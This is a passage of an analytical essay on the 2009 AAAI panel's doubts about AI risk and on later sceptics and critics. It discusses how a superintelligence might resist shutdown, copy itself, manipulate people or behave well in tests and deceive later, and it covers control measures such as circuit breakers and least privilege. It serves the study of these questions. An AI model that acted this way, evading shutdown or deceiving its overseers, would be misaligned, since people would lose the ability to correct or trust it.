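# The "perception of urgency" objection: is alarm about AI risk unfounded, and does it draw attention from near-term harms?

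## What the 2009 Asilomar panel said about urgency

The "perception of urgency" objection holds that alarm about the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) started with futurists rather than AI researchers, that the dangers are remote or imaginary, and that discussing them draws attention from problems AI already causes or soon will. The phrase dates from August 2009, when the two chairs of a panel of leading AI researchers published a short report on its members' views. The panel had met that February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most members doubted that humans would lose control of machines on a large scale, and some attributed the sense of urgency to people outside the field.

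The panelists most doubted the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, each generation faster or more capable than the last. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009), a blog post from when the panel first made the news, quotes the passage. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then do the same, and human intelligence would end up far behind. Good called the first machine of this kind "the last invention that man need ever make".

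Superintelligence is machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability across most domains. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity" for the moment when people create such machines and change becomes so rapid that the human era ends. Many writers use the word more loosely to mean the intelligence explosion. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes.

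### The panel and its members

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the study in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Under its charter, the members had to consider what successes AI might have and when, including machines that match or surpass human abilities, and to respond to concerns about loss of human control. The charter cited Good and Vinge by name, along with popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and said the panel would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". Grosz and Stone (2018), both panel members, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz intended a "largely field-internal reflection".

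AAAI lists twenty-five panel members, including the chairs. Nearly all were prominent AI researchers, such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso, though the list also includes Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Neither Vinge nor any other well-known prophet of the singularity took part. Wallach and Allen (2009), who had just published a book on how to build moral reasoning into machines, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. The panel is good evidence of what established AI researchers thought in 2009, but weaker evidence about AI's long-term future, since it included few of the people who had spent the most time on that subject.

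The members worked by email and phone for several months in three subgroups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led the one on shorter-term disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University led the one on ethics and law. The panel then met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's caption to the group photograph lists nineteen people, so perhaps six members did not attend.

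Members first spoke about the results in public on 15 July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. The programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists six presenters besides the two chairs, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with loss of control.

### Scepticism about an intelligence explosion

The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), came out the next month. It began with the members' "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI and then went through the subgroups one by one.

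McAllester's subgroup had started from popular beliefs. It noted that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tend to focus on radical outcomes and overlook the opportunities and difficulties of deploying ordinary AI applications. Horvitz and Selman divided the radical views into utopian and catastrophic ones. They placed Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who forecast a coming singularity, in the first group, and the fears fed by novels and films about rebellious robots in the second. They wrote that both kinds of forecast frighten people because both involve upheaval, often through a loss of control over the intelligences that people create.

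The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They gave no vote count, probability or time horizon, and no argument for the conclusion.

Campbell (2009), in the New Scientist article *Smart machines*, reported that the panellists at Pasadena agreed unanimously that human-level AI is possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000. They also accepted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines was theoretically possible, but most doubted it would happen in the foreseeable future because no existing project looked likely to produce a system able to improve itself. Panel member Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University added that much AI research aimed to build systems good at one narrow task rather than general intelligence.

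This makes the scepticism narrower than the chairs' summary suggests. It concerned timing and rested on the state of the field in 2009, so it holds only while the field remains in that state. It is also in tension with the range of estimates, because anyone who gives real weight to the 20-year end has a reason to want some preparation.

Panel members shared a sense that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to keep unexpected outcomes to a minimum. Verifying a system here means showing, by proof or systematic checking, that its behaviour stays within bounds set by its designers. The subgroup had also reviewed efforts to write principles to guide autonomous systems. The chairs compared some of these to a formal version of Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people.

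Some panellists went further and asked for technical work to define the intelligence explosion better and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. Good's reasoning shows that a sufficiently able machine could start a chain of improvements, but it leaves open whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and so whether the chain speeds up or dies out. Horvitz and Selman expected such work to improve understanding of how likely these phenomena are, and of their nature and risks.

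Critics took up the next recommendation, in which the subgroup suggested outreach to people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It said scientists should share the reasons for their "overall comfort", educate outsiders about the promise of AI, and bring about "a re-focusing of attention on actionable, shorter-term challenges". This recommendation is in tension with the previous one, because if the field still needed research to find out how likely an intelligence explosion was, it had only a rough basis for telling the public that the likelihood was low. The chairs might reasonably have answered that an informed guess is worth sharing while the research continues, but then the public needed to hear that it was a guess.

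### The shorter-term challenges

Tambe's subgroup picked out several areas where research would pay off sooner:

- AI methods that protect people's privacy, including ways to personalise a service without giving privacy up.
- Better cooperation between people and machines on shared tasks, with smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control.
- Machines that can explain their reasoning, their goals and how unsure they are.
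- Defences against malicious use by criminals, organisations and hostile governments, above all malware that learns about its victims over a long period and then acts in secret.

Waltz's subgroup added questions of ethics and law. It asked who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious and unforeseen mistake, for instance in medical treatment or weapons targeting. It also asked how people are affected by dealing with machines that show care and emotion they do not have.

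The division between these topics and the radical ones is less clean than the word "shorter-term" suggests, because the panel was willing to prepare for a harm that had not yet happened. Horvitz and Selman wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used AI advances for malicious purposes, but they still called for research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". AI-driven malware differed from an intelligence explosion in that the members could picture how somebody would build it. "If we could do it, they could," Mitchell told Campbell, speaking of organised crime.

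The list also differs from what people now mean by near-term harms, which are harms that AI systems already cause or could soon cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes, privacy loss and job loss. It includes privacy and crime but omits unfair or discriminatory decisions and jobs, although John Markoff reported in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that the researchers had discussed threats to employment from self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots.

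### The "perception of urgency" sentence

The sentence comes on the last page of the interim report, in a passage about why the panel met at Asilomar. In 1975 molecular biologists had met there to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of moving genetic material between organisms. They had already halted certain experiments, and their meeting produced guidelines for resuming the work. Horvitz and Selman wanted the panel to be associated with scientists who take responsibility for their work, and they hoped its final report would be as crisp and readable as the biologists' had been. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists "needed urgently" to deal with a rapid series of developments, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that AI scientists found somewhat disappointing.

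The chairs gave several reasons for holding the study: more capable methods, faster adoption in the real world, growing reliance on automation, and toolkits that made advanced techniques available to many more developers. The last reason was a growing interest among non-experts in radical outcomes. The chairs wrote that "some panelists believe" the study "was held amidst a perception of urgency by non-experts" (for example, "a book and a forthcoming movie titled 'The Singularity is Near'") and a "focus of attention, expectation, and concern growing among the general population".

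The wording is modest. It reports what some panellists believed rather than a finding of the panel, and it describes the public mood during the study rather than the origin of worry about AI. Its force comes mostly from the contrast with 1975, when the experts felt the urgency themselves. In 2009, on this account, they observed it in other people.

The example, Kurzweil's 2005 book, is odd for anyone who wants to use the sentence against alarm, because its urgency is closer to excitement than to fear. Horvitz and Selman had themselves placed Kurzweil at the utopian end of the range, and he wrote in the book that AI would be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" and would therefore share human values. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard disputed the panel's reassuring message in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010) and counted Kurzweil among the people offering reassurance.

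That picture of people merging with their machines belongs to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, but the interim report never uses the word "transhumanist". It refers to "futurists", "science-fiction authors" and "non-experts". It also doesn't mention existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Anyone who cites the panel as having traced fear of extinction to transhumanists is therefore adding both the fear of extinction and the transhumanists.

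Horvitz's interviews come closer to supporting the stronger reading, that a quasi-religious movement among technologists had pushed the subject forward and the experts were responding to it. "Technologists are replacing religion," he told the New York Times, and their ideas were "resonating in some ways with the same idea of the Rapture", the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven as the end of the world approaches. Horvitz dated the change to the previous five to eight years. He explained the study by saying that AI scientists would sooner or later have had to make a statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati", or influential technology enthusiasts, and of people very concerned about intelligent machines. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman similarly recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that members found them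 too alarmist.

So the stronger reading does reflect what both chairs thought, but it needs some care. The comparison with the Rapture fits a hope of deliverance better than a fear of disaster, and Markoff's next paragraph was about Kurzweil's technological utopia and its appeal in Silicon Valley. Markoff also named William Joy among the scientists who found the singularity plausible and unnerving, and Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, knew computing well. Horvitz knew that the idea was far older than five to eight years. Markoff told the blogger who had copied out Good's passage that he had first heard of Good from Horvitz.

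Newspaper coverage in July 2009 gave little sign that the panel's message was reassuring. Markoff's article opened with scientists "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" who were debating limits on research. It reported that they generally discounted centralised superintelligences but thought robots able to kill on their own already existed or soon would. Horvitz mentioned the possibility of doing some research in a high-security laboratory. Mitchell said that he went to Asilomar very optimistic, thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect on people's lives.

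### Dissent, and the missing final report

McAllester was the most awkward dissenter for the panel's public message. Days after the New York Times article, in *The Singularity* (2009), the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with McAllester. McAllester would not name a date, but said the singularity could come within the next couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. McAllester expected two milestones. The first, "operational sentience", is the point at which people can easily converse with computers, and McAllester thought people would notice it when automated help systems became helpful. The second, the "AI chain reaction", is a computer that builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. McAllester thought computers would not be able to do everything humans can until after the second milestone.

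In November 2009 McAllester told the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review that the singularity had a 10 percent chance of happening within 25 years and a 90 percent chance within 75. The newspaper also quoted McAllester calling it an "incredibly dangerous scenario", and the 2015 blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* included the remark among similar statements by other researchers. When a reader of the interim report wrote to ask if anyone had yet shared the rationale for the scientists' comfort, McAllester, who was trying hard to bring about a chain reaction, replied that many people had supported the wording but added a personal view that nobody should dismiss the possibility of one in the next few decades.

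McAllester's view does not overturn the majority's, and his estimate of 10 percent in 25 years is compatible with calling the outcome unlikely. But he led the panel's work on control and believed the outcome was nearly certain eventually and very dangerous, and the interim report omits this view. Barbara Grosz of Harvard University, another member, acknowledged more disagreement when she summarized the panel's findings for AI researchers in 2015. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, she listed "differences of opinion" within the field about disruption and loss of control.

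Two outsiders replied in print when a book of essays on the singularity reprinted the interim report in 2012. One was Itamar Arel, who worked on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad, human-like ability. AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* lists him as a speaker at a workshop held two weeks after Asilomar. Arel thought the report reflected disappointment among researchers, who had fallen back on a narrow idea of AI when the breakthrough they once expected did not come. He thought it might well come in the not so distant future, probably with help from neuroscience, and pointed to deep machine learning, which processes information in layers somewhat as the brain's cortex does. Because nobody knew how long people would have before they lost control of such machines, or whether anyone could keep the technology from hostile hands, Arel recommended an open mind and warned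 that dismissal might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". This argument from uncertainty gives no reason to think disaster likely, but it does count against the confident tone of the outreach proposal.

The other reply, from Vinge, the writer who had done most to popularise the singularity, was mild. Vinge agreed with the panel that better tools for collaboration mattered, and ranked them and continued discussion as the most important measures for a good outcome. Vinge wrote that the singularity differed from climate change because talk about it was only partly about avoiding disaster. Nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness", Vinge wrote, since more and more people would join the effort over time, "mostly for happy reasons".

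The final report seems never to have appeared. Markoff expected it before the end of 2009, and Horvitz and Selman called their text an interim summary, a description the 2012 reprint kept. As of 2026, AAAI's page for the panel has only the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and a link to the New York Times article. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first product of a century-long Stanford study that Horvitz modelled on the panel, mentions only "a short written report". In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) looked back on the Asilomar retreat and cited only the AAAI page. The objection therefore relies on a summary of a few pages by two people, which does not include the promised account of why the experts felt comfortable.

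### Four claims in one objection

The objection that grew out of the panel's view is really a bundle, and its parts need different kinds of evidence.

1. The origin claim: futurist or transhumanist advocates, and not AI experts, produced the alarm about long-term AI risk. This is a question of history. The interim report supports it only through the belief of "some panelists", and Horvitz's interviews support it more strongly.
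2. The low-probability claim: an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control is too unlikely to justify the alarm. This is a forecast about technology. Here the panel's backing is clearest, though it came without figures or a stated argument.
3. The distraction hypothesis: attention to catastrophic AI risk, the risk of very large-scale harm whether or not it ends in extinction, reduces attention to near-term harms. This is a claim about how people, funders and lawmakers behave, and researchers can test it. The panel noted that the public dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked practical ones, but offered no evidence that the first habit caused the second.
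4. The priority claim: near-term harms should receive effort before speculative long-term ones. This is a judgement about value, and it depends on how bad each harm would be, how likely it is, and how much good the work would do now. The panel's call to refocus on shorter-term challenges comes close to it, although the same panel wanted research on verification and on the intelligence explosion.

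Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Outsiders are sometimes right, so proving that every early warning came from a novelist would not change the probability of disaster. A remote danger need not distract anybody. Mitchell spent a weekend on the long-term future of AI and afterwards wanted to talk about personal data. Distraction might also be real but justified, if the danger were large enough and early work on it useful. Someone who shared McAllester's forecast could still put near-term harms first, reasoning that nobody yet knew what to do about a chain reaction. The panel preferred problems it called "actionable", but a problem that is not actionable may still be likely.

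## The view that alarm about AI is premature

Two members of the 2009 panel later argued its case in public. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep-learning group before becoming chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worry about evil AI with worry about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote essays arguing that superintelligence was far off and that there would be plenty of warning before it arrived. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, were not on the panel but reached similar conclusions. Together, the four gave the reasons for feeling comfortable that the panel's interim report had left out.

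People who considered alarm about AI premature gave four main reasons: current methods will not produce general intelligence; intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate; nobody can usefully solve a problem before the technology behind it exists; and people will have time and warning to intervene. A reader can reject any one of these reasons and still accept the others.

Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) catalogues about three dozen objections to worry about AI, grouped under priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. They range from "Superintelligence is Impossible" to "Let the Smarter Beings Win". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the risk is grave, likens the sceptics to people who deny climate change. That comparison is unfair to the 2009 panel. He gives the panel as an example directly after defining "AI Risk Deniers" as people who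 reject any concern, even about systems already in use, but the panel had asked for work on privacy, malware and verification. He argues more persuasively that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe, just as an expert on cement isn't necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. The panel's seniority therefore can't settle whether alarm is premature, although its members did know what the systems of their day could do.

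### Current methods and general intelligence

In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015, Ng said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". English-to-Chinese translation systems, he said, had taken in nearly all the world's text that exists in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. Ng concluded that people must learn in a very different way. He described a second limit in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, a Quora answer from his Baidu years. Almost all the value of deep learning, he wrote, came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and such examples are scarce.

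This argument was reasonable in 2015, but the evidence for it no longer holds. Language models now learn mostly from unlabelled text, the kind of learning Ng listed as a hope for the future. By 2025 even Narayanan and Kapoor, the leading critics of alarm about superintelligence, wrote that such models had made a translation application "relatively trivial" to develop and could arguably pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Ng may still be right that people learn from much less data, but this mattered less than he thought. He had also written on Quora that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough and "none of us can predict when there will be one", which is hard to reconcile with his guess that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

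Mitchell's version is harder to refute because it doesn't depend on one task. In a 2021 essay, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell argued that success on a narrow task is not a first step towards general intelligence, though the field had repeatedly treated it as one. No single success can count against this view, so it gives little guidance on when to start worrying. LeCun argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that planning requires, and that human-level AI will need a different design. But he wants to build AI with that design, so his argument gives no reassurance about the long run.

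### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a different argument in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank, and that intelligence is a separate trait. Since a machine has no such evolutionary past, they argued, it would not want to take over unless somebody built in that desire.

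The usual reply, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, is that even without a lust for power, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goal, because each of these helps it reach the goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It becomes dangerous if the designers have specified the goal badly, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

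LeCun also answered this in a 2019 public exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He said that nobody competent would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards and no way to correct it. His argument then depends on the competence of the machines' makers rather than the psychology of the machines, which makes it much less reassuring, since competent people do release faulty software.

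Mitchell gave another reason in a 2024 interview with El País, which Swoboda and colleagues quote. She called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Such a system would surely understand those values, but it might not act on them, just as a fraudster can understand that people value honesty and still deceive them.

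### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars implies that work on AI risk would be unproductive now, as well as that the risk is distant. In the 2015 interview he imagined people dying of pollution on a colonised Mars centuries from now, and a critic asking how anyone today could fail to care about them. "Well, it's just not productive to work on that right now," he said. He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had. Fortune (2016) reported a shorter version from a conference in San Francisco, where Ng added that he had no objection to committees on killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it", though he had already served on one. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, Ng used overpopulation on Alpha Centauri as his example at a symposium where LeCun also appeared.

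Yampolskiy replies that safety methods might take even longer to develop than superintelligence, so a long wait is a reason to start early. He adds that the wait might be short. These replies address the objection that superintelligence is far off, but not the objection that safety work done now would be useless, since extra years don't help if nobody knows what to do.

Ng's point about usefulness was fair in 2015, when nobody knew what kind of system would pose the problem, but it is weaker now. The sceptics' own writings list techniques that researchers have since produced, such as AI systems that judge whether a proposed action is safe, systems that refer a decision to a person when they are unsure, and simple, reliable systems that oversee more capable ones. Ng's comparison also assumes that trouble would build up slowly and in plain view, as overcrowding does, which most people who worry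 about loss of control deny.

### The checkpoints argument

In a 2016 essay for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni relied on a small poll of AAAI fellows, most of whom put superintelligence more than 25 years away. In 2020, in the same magazine, he proposed watching for "canaries", achievements such as self-driving cars and AI doctors that would show human-level AI was getting closer. He thought there would be ample time after they appeared to design off-switches and agree on limits. Yampolskiy notes that Etzioni had been an early leader in AI safety.

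Others have argued that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". In 2023 Blake Richards and three other researchers wrote in the magazine Noema that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and so would want to preserve them until the whole economy ran without human labour. Swoboda and colleagues put this line of thought into premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

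1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after events had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the AI at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene and prevent or reduce the danger.
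4. Therefore people can prevent an existential threat from superintelligent AI by making the right decisions at these points.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint after superintelligence exists would work, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is partly circular, because they include superior persuasion and planning in the definition of superintelligence and then infer that people would lose. It will not persuade someone who doubts that such a machine is possible.

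Their reply about the first checkpoint is stronger. Developers can refuse to build a dangerous system only if they recognise it as dangerous, but new abilities have often appeared in AI models without anyone predicting them, and researchers understand little of how the models work inside. Even if some developers did see the danger, competition would push them to play it down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where the paper's co-author Risto Uuk works, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined. However, many of the laboratories' staff thought the danger remote at the time, and the laboratories might respond differently to a clear one.

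In a related argument that Yampolskiy quotes, Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, says that "all such doomsday scenarios involve a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that a break at any point would stop the disaster. For example, if five safeguards each had an even chance of failing, and failed independently, all five would fail only about 3 percent of the time. But the failures would probably be linked, since a company that ignores one warning because a rival is close behind has the same reason to ignore the next.

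The checkpoints argument therefore shows only that people can prevent the disaster. Most of those who are alarmed already agree, or they would not campaign. But people may not act in time unless somebody is watching the checkpoints.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed form of the sceptical view no longer depends on AI being weak. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that this does not imply sudden upheaval or loss of control. They use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human direction.

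In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use them, and reorganising work and institutions around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and workflows. Self-driving cars took two decades because every round of learning on real roads had to be safe, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say their reasoning would hold however fast AI methods improved, because benefits and harms come from deployment.

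Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that for people to lose control, a capable system must first gain great power and then use it against them. Much safety research focuses on preventing the second step through alignment, the attempt to make a system act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing the first. They recommend audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege", under which each program gets only the access its task requires.

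Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made people the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was never about unaided human biology. They think the best forecasters, with good data and modest tools, are already almost as accurate as the randomness of events allows.

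They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk". In this scenario, an advanced AI pursues something its makers never intended and causes a disaster. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where no amount of observation would remove the uncertainty. The asteroid is a strange example to use against alarm, because astronomers responded to the 2 percent estimate by measuring as fast as they could.

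Narayanan and Kapoor give a more direct reason for doubt, using the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. This argument works well for clumsy systems, but it is much weaker for one that behaves during tests and misbehaves later. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they call deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, partly because defenders can examine a system's internals. Their argument therefore depends on detection keeping up with deception. It may, but we can't judge that from the history of electricity.

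*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects six of the claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that AI will diffuse slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that a risk can be labelled speculative and then given low priority. The essay has two further gaps. It describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, whereas alarm about AI is mostly about outcomes much worse than the median. It also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to hand over control may be strongest.

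Their best argument against alarm is that acting on a false alarm would do harm. Defending against a superintelligence would mean concentrating control of AI in a few hands. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, that concentration would worsen other dangers, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy. They therefore prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks of any kind. They also reject using estimates of the probability of catastrophe to settle the choice, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to base a number on. That objection applies equally to reassuring estimates, such as the one Ng gave a US Senate forum in December 2023, when he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

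### What the sceptics have conceded

Ng has conceded little. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", and he accused the industry of promoting them for its own ends. His timescale does seem to have shortened. In February 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reported that he thought artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was decades away. In 2015 he had spoken of centuries, but he was referring to evil AI, which might come later than general intelligence or never.

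The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concedes more in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), a reply to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually and that AI already does harm, but does not believe machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. He adds that even a hostile superintelligence would need some way to kill everyone, and that nobody has described a convincing one. This counts against forecasts of extinction, but a disaster far short of extinction could still justify alarm.

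Kapoor and Narayanan have made their largest concession on misuse. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that slow diffusion protects jobs, but "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They no longer expect a smooth transition by default, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from cyberattacks. They allow that restricting access to advanced systems might help for a short time. But they still put resilience first, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for governments to control. Their concession also matters for loss of control, since an AI system acting against its owners would not have to wait for organisations to change their habits either, provided it could get the access it needed.

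Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their approach to recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. In the 2025 guide, they thought the field was "nowhere close" to it, and said they rarely discussed the subject because a better technical design could not remove obstacles in the outside world. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, whose first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They now say they take the possibility seriously and want early warning of it.

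The essay's title refers to a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies, and some of their fiercest critics, score high on the first and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Defenders of the status quo score low on the first and high on the second. In medicine, for example, one camp expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the other answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, so they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

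They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, so one of Etzioni's canaries has now appeared. But they maintain that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities, and that alignment is only one part of a broad set of defences. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues say the agents cannot do such research "yet", and plan to repeat the test as models improve. If the agents start to pass, it will no longer be true that no project looks likely to start an intelligence explosion, which was the 2009 panel's main reason for doubting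 one. The case against alarm will then depend on how well institutions cope.

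## The view that warnings of catastrophe hide near-term harms

Ng and Etzioni argued that the danger was remote. Other critics ask who gains and who loses when powerful people warn about it. Most of these critics come from AI ethics, the research community that studies fairness, accountability and harm in the present use of AI. They usually have in mind the AI safety community, which focuses on controlling advanced systems and on severe risks. Many of them also think the danger is imaginary, but their argument could hold even if the danger were real.

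### From a blind spot to a distraction

The argument took shape in October 2016, when Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in Nature. They had helped organise four White House workshops on AI that summer. They observed that hospitals, courts, lenders and employers already used AI to guide decisions, yet researchers had no agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. Meanwhile, they wrote, hypothetical situations "have dominated the public debate". Their main example was a superintelligence that rules or destroys humanity. They also complained that commentators had applied the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, to self-driving cars. Solving the puzzle does not help decide how safe such a car must be before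 it goes on the road, or whether the money would do more good in public transport.

Crawford and Calo proposed "social-systems analysis", which means tracing a system's effects on all parties and asking whether to build it at all. They were milder than later critics, calling thought experiments valuable but insufficient and accusing nobody of bad faith. They made a good case that researchers were neglecting deployed systems, but did not show that fear of superintelligence was the cause. A shortage of funding could explain the neglect just as well.

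The argument became angrier in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI famous. On 28 March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause, which cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days later the paper's writers, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Gebru later extended the charge to a group of futurist ideologies under the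 acronym TESCREAL.

When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton began to warn about AI that May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, also urged people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Hinton and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

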